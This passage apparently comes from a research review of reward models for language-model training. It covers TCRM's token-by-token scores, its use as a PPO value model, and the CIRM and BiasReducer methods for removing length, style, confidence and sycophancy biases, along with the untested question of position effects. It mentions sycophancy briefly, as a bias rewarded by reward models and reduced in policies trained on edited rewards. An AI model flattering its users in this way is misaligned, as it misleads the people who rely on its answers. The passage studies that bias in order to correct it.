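A TCRM model produces a curve of scores along a response. Nikulkov used one to score answers to a prompt for the first ten Fibonacci numbers. When an answer had 10 in place of 8, the score dropped sharply at the wrong number and partly recovered as correct numbers followed. In another answer, the score fell when the response went on to an eleventh number.

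Endings also changed the score. In the earlier question about Italy's capital, a true ending lowered the score of "Rome" at first, but the score then partly recovered. The wrong endings "GA" (the abbreviation for the US state of Georgia) and "also known as The City of Love" also lowered it. These are single examples, but they show a model reacting to an ending's content rather than giving every ending the same bonus or penalty.

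TCRM doesn't require equal weight, however, because nothing in its training compares two orderings of the same response. The invented response about cleaning a drain scored 8 with its safety warning first and 6 with the warning last. Both added loss terms could be small for the model that gave these scores, as long as the partial scores led smoothly to 8 in one version and 6 in the other.

The curve doesn't directly show weight either, because each rise or fall measures how much a token changes the prediction. An opening that lays out a good plan can raise the prediction a lot because good work usually follows. A conclusion that states what earlier steps made obvious may barely move the curve, even if deleting it would lower the final score. Finding a position effect would still require a relocation test, though the two curves could help show where the difference arises.

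The partial scores are also approximate. When a partial score was high, the final score tended to be even higher, so the partial score didn't reflect all the information in the text so far. The score often jumped sharply at the marker that ends a response. Nikulkov expects some jump there because more text could have followed until that point.

TCRM addresses the credit-assignment problem more directly. The collapse that Yuan and colleagues studied began with a value model copied from a reward model that scored unfinished text unreliably. Nikulkov used one frozen TCRM as both the reward model and the value model in PPO. This cut peak memory by 27% and time per training step by 19%, with similar scores from a separate reward model.

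In a variant that added a small trainable component for the value model, the trained policy was no better than one from standard PPO. The judge, Gemini 3 Pro, preferred the TCRM policy's answer on 33.7% of prompts and the standard policy's on 34.3%. On 22.8%, its choice depended on the order of the two answers.

### General corrections that leave out position

Two other methods from 2026 correct several biases at once in reward models that are already trained. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) introduces CIRM, which finds the neurons whose activations correlate most strongly with a feature of the response and replaces those activations with their median values. This affected less than 2% of the neurons in the two models tested.

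CIRM targets length, the number of paragraphs, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. On pairs where the worse response has the more elaborate style, CIRM raised accuracy from 45.7% to 47.6% for one reward model and lowered it from 49.8% to 49.0% for the other. Shinoda and colleagues didn't test position, and their five measurements can't detect it because moving a paragraph from the start of a response to the end leaves them essentially unchanged.

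Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, edit only the final layer, which multiplies the hidden state by a set of weights w. This is closely related to the probe method, because removing p from every hidden state gives the same scores as replacing w with

w_new = w − α(w·p)p

In the two-number example, w changes from (1, 0.5) to (0.4, −0.3), and both hidden states again score 0.7. BiasReducer finds its directions differently, and for each new dataset it selects which edits to apply without using data on which responses people preferred.

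Across five reward models, the correction raised average accuracy by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points on three benchmarks. The 18-point gain is less impressive because Liu and colleagues built that benchmark from pairs in which people preferred the shorter response, so any penalty for length would tend to help, and average accuracy still reached only 50.8%. They also trained two policies on an edited reward model, which is closer to what Lamparth and colleagues recommend. Both policies were less wordy and less sycophantic than those trained on the original rewards, with similar or better quality.

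BiasReducer covers length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. Liu and colleagues used part of Zhou and colleagues' benchmark but left out its position test, which wouldn't apply to these models anyway.

In that benchmark's one test involving openings, Zhou and colleagues added a statement of the speaker's gender or race, such as "I am a woman", to the start of the better response. This reversed 15% to 55% of the seven reward models' correct verdicts. They didn't try the statement at the end, so its position may have made no difference.

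Both the probe method and BiasReducer could probably be adapted to correct position effects within a response. Researchers would need pairs of responses that read equally well, with the same passage near the start of one and near the end of the other. They would also have to decide how much of the position preference to remove, because readers may have good reasons to want some things first.

Fein and colleagues faced a similar choice with expressions of confidence, which a reward model should favor only when the answer is correct. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the correlation between the confidence it preferred and the correctness of its choice was 0.35. Removing half of the confidence directions did not change this correlation, but removing all of them lowered it to 0.13. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, removing all of them raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39.
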